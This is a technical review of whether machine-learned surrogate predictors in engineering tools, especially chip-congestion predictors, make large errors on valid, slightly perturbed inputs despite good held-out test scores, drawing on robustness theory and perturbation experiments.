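# Whether learned predictors in engineering tools fail on valid inputs that their test sets miss

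## What a held-out test measures and what counts as a valid change to an input

A learned predictor, or surrogate, is a model trained on examples to estimate the result of a slower simulation, calculation or measurement. Engineers and scientists use such predictors to forecast weather, estimate the forces between atoms, reconstruct medical images and design computer chips. The reference solver is the slow, trusted program whose answers the predictor reproduces. Developers usually judge a predictor by its average error on examples kept out of training. A predictor might pass that test and still give badly wrong answers on legitimate inputs very close to the ones in the test. Holtz and Cheng (2024), in *On Robustness and Generalization of ML-Based Congestion Predictors*, found this failure in software that predicts where the wiring on a chip will be too dense. Whether the failure also occurs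 elsewhere in engineering and science is an open question, and answering it requires carefully defining "error", "legitimate" and "also occurs".

### Predicting congestion on a chip

A digital chip contains tens of thousands to many millions of cells, the small blocks that do logic or store a bit. Placement sets the position of each cell, and routing connects the cells with wires. A chip has many layers of wiring, so one wire can cross above another, which *VeriLoC* (2025) compares to a flyover in a road network. Congestion occurs when too many wires have to pass through the same small area. In the worst case, there are not enough layers for the wires, and the designers must redo the placement or even rewrite part of the circuit.

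Routing software works in two stages. The global router divides the chip into a grid of small rectangles, here called tiles, and decides which tiles each connection will pass through. A detailed router then picks the exact tracks. Sheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HGRP*, give the usual definition of congestion in a tile:

congestion = max(demand − capacity, 0) / capacity

A tile that needs 25 wires but has room for 20 has a congestion of 0.25, and a tile with spare room has a congestion of zero.

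*Graph Computation Meets Circuit Algebra* (Kim, 2026) reports that a single round of placement and routing takes days in many cases. A designer therefore cannot run the router after every adjustment to check for congestion, but a learned predictor can estimate it during placement. *CircuitNet* (Chai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced an open dataset for training such a predictor. It contains 10,242 layouts, produced by running six processor designs through commercial design software, each under 2,160 combinations of settings, and discarding failed runs. The network in CircuitNet's *Tutorial* takes three maps of a layout as input: the positions of the large fixed blocks, a rough estimate of wire density, and a similar estimate based on the cells' connection points. It outputs a map of congestion over the whole layout, divided into tiles that measure 2.25 micrometres on a side, according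 to CircuitNet's *Basic Properties*. The reference solver is the commercial global router, and its map counts as the correct answer.

### What held-out error measures

A held-out split is the part of a dataset that developers keep out of training and use to estimate error. To test a congestion predictor, they run the network on each held-out layout and compare its map with the router's. Chai and colleagues report a normalised root-mean-square error of 0.040, which is roughly the typical error on a tile as a fraction of the range of true values, and a structural similarity of 0.80, where 1 means the two maps match in pattern.

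Averages like these hide a lot about a network's performance even on unchanged inputs, because most tiles have no congestion and are easy to get right. Sheng and colleagues trained five versions of their own network whose normalised errors all lay between 0.0336 and 0.0338. They then tested how well each version picked out the most congested tiles, which is what a designer needs, and the F1 scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.54. F1 combines the share of flagged tiles that are congested with the share of congested tiles that the network flags.

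Held-out error estimates future error only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, and in the same proportions. How the developers split the data determines which future inputs the estimate applies to.

In CircuitNet, a layout can have up to seven relatives that differ from it only in the pattern of the power grid. If a random split puts 70 per cent of the layouts into training, the chance that all seven relatives stay out is 0.3 to the seventh power, or about 2 in 10,000. Nearly every test layout would then have a close relative in the training data. The resulting score is a fair estimate of how the network will do on another setting of a familiar circuit, but a poor guide to its performance on a new circuit.

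A grouped split never divides a family of related examples, such as all layouts of one circuit, between training and test data. *Intelligent Circuit Design and Implementation with Machine Learning* (2022) describes a predictor tested on five circuits with at least 300 layouts each. For each test circuit, the training data came only from the other four, to prevent information from leaking from test to training. Sheng and colleagues train on four of the CircuitNet designs and hold out the remaining two. *AiEDA* (2025) divides 30 designs into 19 for training, 3 for validation and 8 for testing.

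Even with grouping, we must still assume that a new circuit resembles the circuits in the test. *LHNN* (2022) had 15 circuits to divide, and random divisions gave extremely variable scores because the training circuits were sometimes much more or less congested than the test circuits. *LHNN* therefore compared all 3,003 ways of dividing the circuits into ten and five, and fixed the division in which the two sides had the most similar congestion. This makes comparisons between models steadier, but it also makes the test set resemble the training set by design, so the score is of little help to someone whose next chip is unusually congested.

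A distribution shift occurs when the inputs in use differ from those in training and testing. *VeriHGN* (2026) reports a clear example. Its developers trained congestion predictors on chips from one manufacturing generation, either 14 or 28 nanometres, and tested them on the other. In one direction, the new predictor retained 47.1 per cent of its performance and an older predictor retained 38.5 per cent. Kim regards shift between manufacturing processes, cell libraries and design tools as the central open question for industrial use.

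The failure in the 2024 study occurs on layouts from the test set after a small share of the cells have moved a very short way. It requires no new circuit or process, unlike the familiar distribution shift when a predictor is used on a different generation of chips. A standard test set contains finished layouts, and averaging the error over them doesn't measure how the predictor behaves on slightly altered versions of each one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, call held-out error "necessary but incomplete" for a similar reason, because a model can have an acceptable average error and still break relations that ought to hold when the input changes.

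### Four ways of knowing the correct answer after a change

A valid perturbation is a change to an input that leaves it a legitimate input for the tool, with a correct answer that somebody knows or can check. This is easy with photographs, since anyone can see that a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. But nobody can see congestion by looking at the coordinates of 45,000 cells, so studies of engineering tools need another basis for determining the correct answer after the change. That basis is the study's validity standard, and four such standards are in use.

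Sometimes a change to an input cannot affect the answer because of how the solver works. Holtz and Cheng let a cell move only within its own tile. The global router uses tiles rather than exact positions, so its solution stays the same and it doesn't need to be rerun. Li and colleagues use a similar relation for fluid simulation. Their network represents the fluid on a mesh of numbered points, and renumbering the points changes nothing physical. This kind of guarantee is the cleanest standard, but it covers only what the argument behind it establishes. In the chip example, the argument covers global routing but doesn't establish what the detailed router would do.

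The most general way to find the correct answer for a changed input is to run the reference solver on it. This works even when the change should alter the answer, but it requires one slow run for each input checked. *PPAPlace* (2026) gives an idea of the scale that is possible. It ran 500 placements per circuit through an open-source design flow, as far as global routing, to obtain the timing, power and area of each. The purpose was to make training data, but the same procedure would supply the correct answer for a perturbed layout.

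A known physical law can be used to predict how the answer should respond to a change in the input. For example, if a channel with fluid flowing past a cylinder is reflected top to bottom, the flow should be reflected too. For such an expectation to serve as a test, Li and colleagues require that it have a basis in the physics or the software, that its preconditions hold, that the boundary conditions still fit after the change, and that the tolerance be larger than the numerical error of the measurement itself. Their reflection relation meets these conditions only approximately, so they treat it as a stress test rather than an exact symmetry.

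Some studies check only that each changed input stays within a range that could occur. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) trained four networks to predict pressure and velocity in a heat exchanger from 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heating of the wall at 100 points. All four had test errors between 1.3 and 1.5 per cent. They then searched for changes to between one and ten inputs, keeping each new value within one standard deviation of its training average, and reported maximum errors of 37 to 63 per cent, depending on the network.

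Those errors are not errors in the ordinary sense. Write f for the predictor, S for the solver, x for the original input and x′ for the changed one. Then

f(x′) − S(x′) = [f(x) − S(x)] + [f(x′) − f(x)] − [S(x′) − S(x)]

The error after an input is changed equals the error before, plus the change in the prediction, minus the change in the correct answer. When the input change is constructed so that the correct answer stays the same, a large jump in the prediction is a large error. Roy and colleagues measure only how far the network's prediction moves from its own earlier prediction. How much the correct answer changes is unknown, but it certainly does change in some cases. For three of the four networks, every successful change to a single input altered the speed or temperature of the incoming fluid, and a real heat exchanger responds to those too.

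A follow-up, *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026), argues that the equations are well-posed, so a small change in input gives a nearly identical solution. If correct, this would close the gap. The argument raises the case to the standard of physical expectation, and it may well be right. But well-posedness guarantees only that the solution varies continuously with the input. It doesn't determine how much the flow changes when the inlet speed rises from about 4.5 to 4.8 metres per second, as in some of the examples in Roy and colleagues. Running the solver on the changed inputs would show this. Each simulation takes 45 to 90 minutes, so checking a hundred changed inputs would occupy one 16-core machine for roughly three to six days.

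Range checks also don't guarantee that a change is valid. In the heat-exchanger data, the wall heating always follows half a sine wave, so it falls to almost nothing at both ends of the channel. The search could replace any point with a value between 6,285 and 18,891 watts per square metre. Each of these values is ordinary on its own, but at the end of the channel it produces a sudden jump that no training profile contains. For one of the four networks, the damaging changes cluster at that end. A real wall could perhaps be heated that way, but the input then looks more like a distribution shift than a small change to a familiar case.

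### Too much response, too little, and how to look for each

A predictor is over-sensitive when its prediction changes much more than the correct answer does. In the congestion failure, for example, the predicted map changes although the routing stays the same. A predictor is under-sensitive when its prediction stays the same although the correct answer changes. This can be just as harmful in use, because the prediction doesn't show designers when they have fixed a real problem or created one.

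The choice of validity standard limits which of these a study can find. A change that keeps the correct answer the same by construction cannot expose under-sensitivity, because the predictor should not respond to it. A study that records only how far the prediction moves will score an unresponsive predictor as perfectly robust. One of the heat-exchanger networks may be under-sensitive. Its output hardly depends on the 100 wall-heating values, although heating drives part of the flow in these simulations. But its test error is about as low as that of the other three networks, which suggests that heating has little effect on pressure and velocity in this dataset. Only recomputing the correct answers for changed heating values could show which explanation is right.

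Studies also differ in how they pick the change. A random perturbation is a valid change drawn by chance, without reference to the predictor, and shows how common bad inputs are near a typical one. A worst-case perturbation is a valid change found by searching for the one that most damages the prediction, which shows whether there are any bad inputs nearby. The two methods can give very different results. On one heat-exchanger network, random changes to three inputs moved the prediction by more than 30 per cent in 1.0 per cent of trials, while a search found changes that did so for 94.5 per cent of test inputs.

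Worst cases can matter even when nobody is trying to sabotage the tool. Holtz and Cheng point out that the congestion network they tested comes from a method that also computes how predicted congestion changes as each cell moves, which a placement program can use to lower the prediction. A program that does this searches for layouts that the network rates as uncongested. Some of these layouts will be good, but the network may be wrong about others.

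### Three meanings of "does the failure generalise?"

In machine learning, "generalisation" normally means good performance on new data. Here the word applies to failures, which might generalise in three different senses.

If a search finds a layout on which the predictor fails, the predictor might also fail on other inputs of the same tool, but the search proves only that a bad input exists. To learn whether the predictor is unreliable across its range, researchers have to repeat the search on many layouts and report how often it succeeds.

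The weakness might extend to other model designs for the same task. Holtz and Cheng tried two kinds of network, and Roy and colleagues tried four. With three inputs changed, the four networks' predictions moved by more than 30 per cent in 13.1, 22.6, 25.2 and 94.5 per cent of cases, which is a reason not to read much into equal test scores. Single-input changes found for the most vulnerable network had the same effect on the other networks only 2 to 6 per cent of the time. Designs can therefore share a weakness without failing on the same inputs, in which case comparing their predictions might catch some of the errors.

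The result might extend to other kinds of tool. Holtz and Cheng write that their work "generalizes to arbitrary predictive models integrated in EDA pipelines", where EDA (electronic design automation) means chip-design software. This is plausible, but all their experiments are on congestion, so it is a conjecture for timing, power and manufacturing predictors. It has no direct bearing on weather or molecular predictors, which need separate evidence.

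Such evidence comes in several forms. Mathematical proofs can show that a predictor with a low average error may still make large errors on nearby inputs, but not that any particular tool does. Perturbation experiments look for such errors in specific models trained for chips, fluid flow, weather, image reconstruction, molecules and materials. Regrouped or newly collected test data show how much an ordinary test score depends on having related examples in the training set. Experience in use shows which failures engineers and scientists encounter. Attempts to make predictors more robust, or to check their answers as they run, test whether these errors can be reduced or detected.

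## Mathematical reasons a good test score can coexist with nearby errors

A test score is an average over inputs, so a good score does not rule out a high maximum error, which is what a search for bad inputs looks for. Mathematical analysis can show how far the maximum may exceed the average and how close to a familiar input the large errors may lie.

### Average risk and worst-case risk

Write f for the predictor and y(x) for the correct answer at input x, which for a surrogate is the output of the reference solver. The loss is the penalty for a wrong answer, such as the squared error. Then

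average risk = E[ loss(f(x), y(x)) ]

where E is the average over the inputs that the tool will meet. Held-out error estimates this quantity. The worst-case risk is

worst-case risk = E[ max over valid z near x of loss(f(z), y(z)) ]

Adversarial risk is the average, over inputs x, of the largest loss at any valid input within a fixed distance of x. It is never lower than the average risk, because x is itself one of the inputs considered.

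Much of the theory comes from image classification and uses y(x) in place of y(z). For example, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compares the prediction for the changed image with the label of the original. Using the original label is harmless for most images but not for a fluid simulation. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes definitions that compare the new prediction with the old prediction, the old correct answer, or the new correct answer. According to *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019), the last comparison is usually impossible because nobody has labels for the changed inputs.

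For surrogates, the reference solver can supply the correct outputs for changed inputs. In *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, Sun (2025) reruns the solver at each changed input during the search. In one fluid-flow example, the search raised the error from 34.82 to 263.9, and all of that increase is real error because each prediction is compared with the solver's output for the same input.

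### What 3,000 test cases can rule out

Suppose a developer counts a prediction as a failure when its error exceeds some tolerance, and finds a failure rate of p̂ on n independent test cases. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that p̂ is far from the true rate p:

P( |p̂ − p| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). For n = 3,000 this is 0.0248, so at 95 per cent confidence the true failure rate lies within about 2.5 percentage points of the measured one.

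The bound holds for any predictor, but only if the test cases are drawn independently from the inputs the predictor receives in use. Layouts of the same circuit are not independent draws. If 3,000 layouts came from only 15 circuits, it would be cautious to set n to 15 when applying the bound to new circuits, and the margin would grow to 35 percentage points.

Even with perfect sampling, Hoeffding's inequality bounds only the average risk. A predictor could be right on all 3,000 test inputs and wrong at a point very close to each of them, and the bound would still hold. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes held-out testing as a guarantee about aggregate performance on future data from the same source.

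Rare failures show how little a test set may reveal. If one input in 100,000 fails, the chance that 3,000 test cases contain at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^3000 ≈ 0.03

so 97 per cent of such test sets would show no failures at all. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, the developer would need about 300,000 cases. But a design program that examines a million independent candidates will meet ten failures on average, and its chance of meeting none is about 1 in 22,000. If the program keeps the candidate with the best prediction, and the failures are predictions that are much too favourable, it will probably keep a failure. Successive candidates in a real optimiser resemble each other, so the exact figures don't carry over.

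### Many small changes that add up

The rare-region calculation does not explain why errors would occur close to ordinary inputs. One possible reason is that engineering inputs contain very many numbers.

Suppose a predictor adds up n inputs, each with the same weight w, and every input changes by ε. If each change is up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and the output typically moves by wε√n. If all the inputs change in the same direction, the output moves by wεn, which is √n times as far, or 100 times as far for n = 10,000. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) proposed this effect as the reason that image classifiers fail after changes too small to see.

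For a surrogate, what counts is how far the difference between predictor and solver moves. Suppose the solver is also linear, with a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 inputs, and training has left each of the predictor's weights wrong by 0.001, some too high and some too low. If the inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the correct output has a standard deviation of 1 and the predictor's typical error is 0.1. Now change every input by 0.1, choosing each sign to match the error in that weight. The error shifts by

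10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1

which is ten times the typical test error. Random changes of the same size shift it by about 0.01, and a tester would hardly notice. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) has a related result for linear classifiers, in which nearby errors depend on the angle between the learned weights and the true ones, and on how far the input lies from each decision boundary.

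Deep networks are not linear, and there is direct evidence against applying this explanation to them. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed the exact output of networks along straight lines through the input space. The networks it examined are made up of many linear pieces, and the lines crossed far more pieces in directions chosen by a standard attack than in random directions. The sum above shows that a large number of inputs is enough to make even a very simple model fragile, but deep networks may fail for other reasons.

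### From errors under noise to errors nearby

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, use a geometric result about how far a typical noisy input lies from the nearest input on which a predictor fails. The result doesn't require the predictor to be linear. A noisy input is an input x₀ with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to each of its n coordinates. E is the set of inputs on which the predictor fails, and μ is the probability that a noisy input lands in E.

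In the simplest case, E is everything beyond a flat boundary. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is a one-dimensional normal variable with standard deviation σ. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. If a share μ of the noisy inputs (with μ below one half) falls in E, the boundary is at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from x₀. For μ = 1 per cent, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the distance is 2.33σ. Half of the noisy inputs fall on the boundary's side of x₀, so they are closer to E than x₀ is.

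The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends this to sets of any shape. Among all sets with the same μ, the half-space has the fewest points near it. In symbols,

P( distance to E ≤ r ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ )

The right-hand side equals one half when the argument of the outer Φ is zero, which happens at r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So at least half of all noisy inputs lie within a distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure, whatever the shape of E.

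This distance doesn't depend on n, but the typical length of the noise is σ√n. For small colour images with 3,072 numbers each and σ = 0.1, the noise moves an image by about 5.54. With a 1 per cent error rate, half of the noisy images lie within 0.23 of an error, about 1/24 of that distance. Reducing the error rate from 1 per cent to one in a million only roughly doubles the distance to an error, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ.

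Ford and colleagues assume that noise leaves the correct label unchanged, but the inequality doesn't need this because it holds for any set. For a surrogate, E can be the set of inputs where the prediction differs from the recomputed answer by more than a tolerance. The failure rate under noise, μ, has to be measured separately, because an ordinary held-out score doesn't provide it. The error at the nearest failure may exceed the tolerance only slightly, so a claim about badly wrong answers requires knowing how often the predictor is badly wrong under noise.

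The theorem also concerns the noisy inputs, not x₀ itself. For the original images the evidence is experimental. In several image classifiers, a search found errors at roughly the distance expected if the boundary were flat. The exception was a classifier of handwritten digits given adversarial training, in which developers add worst-case perturbed examples and their correct answers to the training data. It resisted small changes better than an ordinary network, but under noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2 per cent, against the ordinary network's 96.9. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), which made an earlier isoperimetric argument for artificial data, likewise warned that the relation between test error and robustness may be more complicated for real data, because adversarial training had improved robustness without reducing test error.

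### Models with equal scores

D'Amour and colleagues show that models with the same test score can have nearby errors to different degrees, so the task alone need not determine these errors. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many predictors with about the same held-out error. Arbitrary choices, such as the random starting weights, then decide which one the developer gets.

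Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the early weeks, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early data determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and D fit equally well. These pairs predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

A more relevant example is a regression network with random weights in the first layer and trained weights in the second. Two such networks with different random weights have nearly the same test error. But for either network, some small shift applied equally to all test inputs roughly triples its error and leaves the other network almost unaffected. The shift must be computed from the weights of the network it targets, so this is a worst case and does not show what random variation would do.

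The same pattern appears in full-sized networks and without any search. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. Their accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Standard test scores were almost no help in predicting which networks would do better on the pixelated images. Some fragility therefore depends on which model training happens to produce. A sturdier model with an equally good score may exist, but engineers cannot identify it from that score.

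### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

A more pessimistic view is that good scores and robustness conflict, and Tsipras and colleagues prove that they can. In their example, a classifier must predict a label of +1 or −1 from one strong feature, which matches the label 95 per cent of the time, and d weak features. Each weak feature equals the label times a small number η, plus noise with standard deviation 1. With η = 3/√d, the average of the weak features gives the right label more than 99 per cent of the time.

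For d = 10,000, η is only 0.03. Shifting every weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong label reverses their average, although each shift is tiny compared with the noise. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is unaffected by these shifts, but its accuracy is only 95 per cent. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, regardless of the amount of training data, any classifier with ordinary accuracy 1 − δ has accuracy of at most 19δ under such shifts. A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy is therefore at most 19 per cent accurate under them.

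Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real images are not like this. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four standard datasets. Apart from a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance was at least three times the size of the changes that attacks on those datasets usually make. If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each point to the nearest class, and no change smaller than r will alter a correct answer. An accurate and robust classifier therefore exists, and Yang and colleagues blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy seen in practice. But their proof assumes complete knowledge of where each class lies, so it doesn't show how to find such a classifier from limited data.

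Part of the disagreement comes from how an adversarial change is defined. After the shift in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, most of the evidence in the input favours the opposite label, so even an ideal statistician would usually choose it. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) modifies the definition and finds that the trade-off disappears.

The reply is stronger for surrogates than for images. A perfect copy of the solver has zero average risk and, if the correct answer is recomputed after each change to the input, zero worst-case risk, so the task does not force a trade-off between them. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (2020) derives a trade-off that persists with unlimited data, but it keeps the correct answer fixed when the input changes, which penalises a model for following the true function. The result also depends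 on how the size of a change is measured. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that the trade-off can vanish when size is measured by Euclidean length.

Limited data can still create a conflict between robustness and accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) studies a linear problem in which the true function makes no errors on ordinary or perturbed inputs. Adding perturbed examples with correct answers to a small training set can still make the fitted model worse on ordinary inputs. In the paper's image experiments, the loss of accuracy shrank as the training set grew. For a surrogate, the trade-off would therefore depend partly on how many solver runs the developers can generate for training.

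### Recent theory for regression models and surrogates

Most engineering predictors output numbers and not classes, and work from 2025 and 2026 treats that case directly. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, derive the best worst-case risk that any method can guarantee when it learns a smooth function from n noisy examples. For functions with at least one bounded derivative, the squared error is of the order of

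r² + n^(−2β/(2β+d))

where r is the size of the allowed change, d the number of inputs and β the smoothness of the function. The second term is the usual error from limited data. As long as r² is smaller than that term, allowing changes does not worsen the order of the risk. But this theory too compares the new prediction with the old correct answer, so r² largely reflects how far the true function itself can move.

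The same issue affects a theorem by Roy and colleagues about neural operators, the type of surrogate in their heat-exchanger study. Suppose a surrogate approximates the solver's values to within a, and its derivatives to within La for some constant L. They prove that as a goes to zero, the damage from input changes of a fixed size tends to the sensitivity of the true operator, not to zero. They call this an impossibility result for accuracy and robustness. But a perfect copy of the solver would count as vulnerable by this measure. If we recompute the solver's answer for each changed input, their assumption leads to the opposite conclusion, because a change of size r can increase the error by at most Lar, which goes to zero as a does.

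The predictor's derivatives therefore need to match the solver's. Sun defines a robust surrogate by this condition, so its output may change with the input as long as the solver's output changes in the same way. An ordinary test score compares only values, so a predictor can match the solver closely at every test point and still have the wrong slope there.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, describe one way a predictor can score well on a test set but have large errors at nearby inputs. Large networks often fit their training data almost exactly, including any random errors in the training answers. In one simulation, Peng and Yang fitted a smooth estimate to 80 noisy observations of the curve x³ − x. They then made a second estimate that was identical except at the 80 training inputs, where it jumped to within 0.3 of the noisy observation.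 Both had a median test loss of 0.072, since a new input almost never coincides with a training input. When a search for larger errors could shift each test input by up to 0.05, the median loss rose to 0.158 for the smooth estimate and 0.489 for the second.

The general theorem is that no method that fits noisy data this closely can achieve the best worst-case risk, whatever the design of the network. More data can make the problem worse, because each new example may add another spike. However, the extra term in the risk comes entirely from random errors in the training answers. A solver that always returns the same output for the same input produces no such errors, although one that stops before converging may leave similar errors. The mechanism therefore seems more relevant to predictors trained on measurements than to those trained on solver output.

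Learning can be difficult even when the training answers are exact. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, point out that low expected error is not enough for some problems in the computational sciences, and count the examples needed to guarantee accuracy on every input. According to *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (2021), the work needed to guarantee a maximum error of ε from samples alone grows at least as fast as ε^(−d), where d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs and an error of 0.1, ε^(−d) is ten billion.

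*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) extends this to surrogates whose inputs are whole functions, such as a temperature profile. The guaranteed root-mean-square error can fall no faster than 1/√N with N training examples, so reducing it tenfold takes at least a hundred times as much data. The guaranteed maximum error cannot fall at a rate of N^(−b) for any b above zero. These limits apply to guarantees that cover every function in a very large class. A particular solver is a single function with known physics and may be far easier to learn.

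Guarantees exist for some simpler models. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) derives rigorous estimates of risk under adversarial changes for support vector regression, an established curve-fitting method, and extends them to a wider family of optimisation-based methods. The user has to specify which changes to guard against.

### Applying the theorems to a particular tool

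None of these results can show that a given tool makes large errors on valid inputs. The rare-region calculation assumes a failure rate that nobody has measured, and the linear one assumes that every input can change independently. In a real design the inputs constrain each other (cells cannot overlap, for example), so the most damaging combination of small changes may not be a valid input. Adding Gaussian noise can also produce invalid inputs, so some of the nearby failures that the isoperimetric result implies may be on inputs that no engineer would supply.

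The details of the tool can also determine whether small changes to a design alter its predictions, regardless of dimension. Suppose a congestion predictor received only the number of cells in each tile and the tiles that each wire connects. Moving cells within their tiles would not change its input, so no such move could change its prediction, even on a chip with millions of cells. A predictor that receives maps computed from exact cell positions lacks this guarantee, and experiments are needed to measure how much its predictions change.

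## Perturbation experiments on chip-design predictors

Holtz and Cheng moved cells within their tiles, which leaves the global routing unchanged, and measured how inaccurate the predicted congestion could become.

### The search for damaging moves

The experiments tested two networks on layouts from CircuitNet. The convolutional network treats the maps of a layout as an image, and the graph network treats the circuit as a set of connected cells. Each change to a layout could move at most a fixed share of the cells, either 1 or 5 per cent, and every moved cell had to stay in its own tile. The design RISCY-a has 44,836 cells, so the 1 per cent limit allows 448 to move. Its layouts are roughly 300 micrometres wide and a tile measures 2.25 micrometres, so no cell moves further than about 1 per cent of the layout's width.

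The search method, projected gradient descent, alternates between making the prediction worse and making the layout permissible again. The program uses the network's weights to calculate how a tiny move of each cell would affect the prediction, then shifts the cells in the direction that worsens it most. It returns any cell that has left its tile to the nearest point inside. It then keeps the 1 or 5 per cent of moves that bring the layout closest to the one the shift produced, and puts all other cells back. It repeats this 100 times, with steps that shrink from two tile widths to a tenth of one. It runs the search from five random starting points and keeps the layout that worsens the prediction most.

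Holtz and Cheng ran the search with two goals. The first was to lower the congestion score, the average of the squared predicted congestion over all tiles. This version doesn't need the router's map, so it resembles what a placement program does when it tries to reduce predicted congestion. The second goal was to increase the difference between the prediction and the router's map. For comparison, Holtz and Cheng also picked 1 per cent of the cells at random and moved each as far as its tile allowed.

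The table gives averages over the test layouts. "Error" is the normalised root-mean-square error, and "similarity" is the structural similarity between the predicted map and the router's.

| Change to the layout | Convolutional: error | similarity | score | Graph: error | similarity | score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.039 | 0.804 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.813 | 0.011 |
| Random, 1% of cells | 0.042 | 0.797 | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.797 | 0.013 |
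| Search for a low score, 1% | 0.079 | 0.626 | 0.0012 | 0.074 | 0.613 | 0.0013 |
| Search for a low score, 5% | 0.095 | 0.515 | 0.0011 | 0.089 | 0.503 | 0.0012 |
| Search for a large error, 1% | 0.106 | 0.453 | 0.011 | 0.174 | 0.446 | 0.011 |
| Search for a large error, 5% | 0.147 | 0.433 | 0.011 | 0.184 | 0.422 | 0.013 |

Moving cells at random hardly affects either network's error. When a search chooses the moves, moving the same number of cells adds about 25 times as much error for the convolutional network and 39 times as much for the graph network. Letting the search move five times as many cells increases the error only somewhat more, so most of the added error comes from a few well-chosen cells.

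The graph network is more accurate than the other predictor on unchanged layouts, but its error is larger on layouts found by searching for errors. An engineer who chose between them by test score would pick the predictor with the larger worst-case error.

When the search aims for a large error, the congestion score barely changes while the similarity falls to about 0.45. The network still predicts about the same amount of congestion but puts it in the wrong places, so a designer who looked only at the total would miss the error. *AiEDA* reports that its own congestion predictor overestimates congestion but preserves the relative pattern, which it describes as sufficient for guiding placement. The search finds inputs on which the network tested here gets that relative pattern wrong.

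### How bad the errors are

Holtz and Cheng describe the layouts from the search for a low score as ones that the network predicts to be "congestion-free", and report that predicted congestion falls by up to 90 per cent. The table shows the score falling by 88 or 89 per cent. But the score averages squared values, so its square root is a better guide to the typical level of predicted congestion. For the convolutional network, the square root falls from about 0.10 to 0.035, or by 65 per cent. This is a serious error, since the true congestion has not changed, but the network still predicts some congestion.

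Holtz and Cheng also apply two limits from earlier work, under which a predictor is good if its error is below 0.2 and its similarity is above 0.8. These limits are not very informative here. Even the worst average error in the table is below 0.2. Similarity is only just above 0.8 on unchanged layouts, so even random moves push it below the limit. Holtz and Cheng report that nearly all layouts have a similarity below 0.8 after the search, but many of the unchanged layouts were probably below it too. They also report that 60 per cent of layouts have an error above 0.15, but their limit was 0.2.

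The errors are easier to judge against a blank map, which predicts no congestion anywhere. The unperturbed convolutional network has a score of 0.010 and a small error, so the typical size of the true values must be near 0.1. If the maps run from 0 to 1, a blank map would have an error of about 0.1, which is within the limit of 0.2. The convolutional network's error is 0.106 after the search has moved 1 per cent of the cells, compared with less than half that for the unaltered layout. By this measure, its prediction for the altered layout is about as useful as a blank map.

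The results cover the whole test set of about 3,000 layouts, rather than a few picked examples. Holtz and Cheng took their division of the data, 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing, from CircuitNet. They don't say whether all layouts of a circuit fall on the same side, and the ratio doesn't show this, because dividing six designs into four and two would give a similar 67 and 33 per cent. If the division was random, the test layouts have near-copies in the training data, and the errors occur on circuits the network was trained on. Either way, Holtz and Cheng compare the same layouts before and after the moves, so the division cannot explain the difference.

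### Why a small move can change the input so much

Both networks receive features computed from cell positions. One of these is RUDY, short for rectangular uniform wire density, a quick estimate of how much wiring an area will need. A net is a set of pins that a wire must connect, and its bounding box is the smallest rectangle that contains all of them. RUDY assumes that the net needs a wire as long as the box's width plus its height, and spreads that length evenly over the box:

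density = (width + height) / (width × height) = 1/width + 1/height

The RUDY value at any location is the sum of the densities of all the nets whose boxes cover it.

Because the density is calculated by dividing by the box's width and height, it is extremely sensitive to small pin moves when the box is small. Suppose two connected pins are in neighbouring tiles of the same row, each halfway across its tile, so that they are 2.25 micrometres apart horizontally and 2 micrometres apart vertically. The density is 1/2.25 + 1/2 = 0.94. If each pin moves 1 micrometre horizontally towards the other, both stay in their own tiles, so nothing changes for the global router. But the box is now only 0.25 micrometres wide, and the density rises almost fivefold to 1/0.25 + 1/2 = 4.5.

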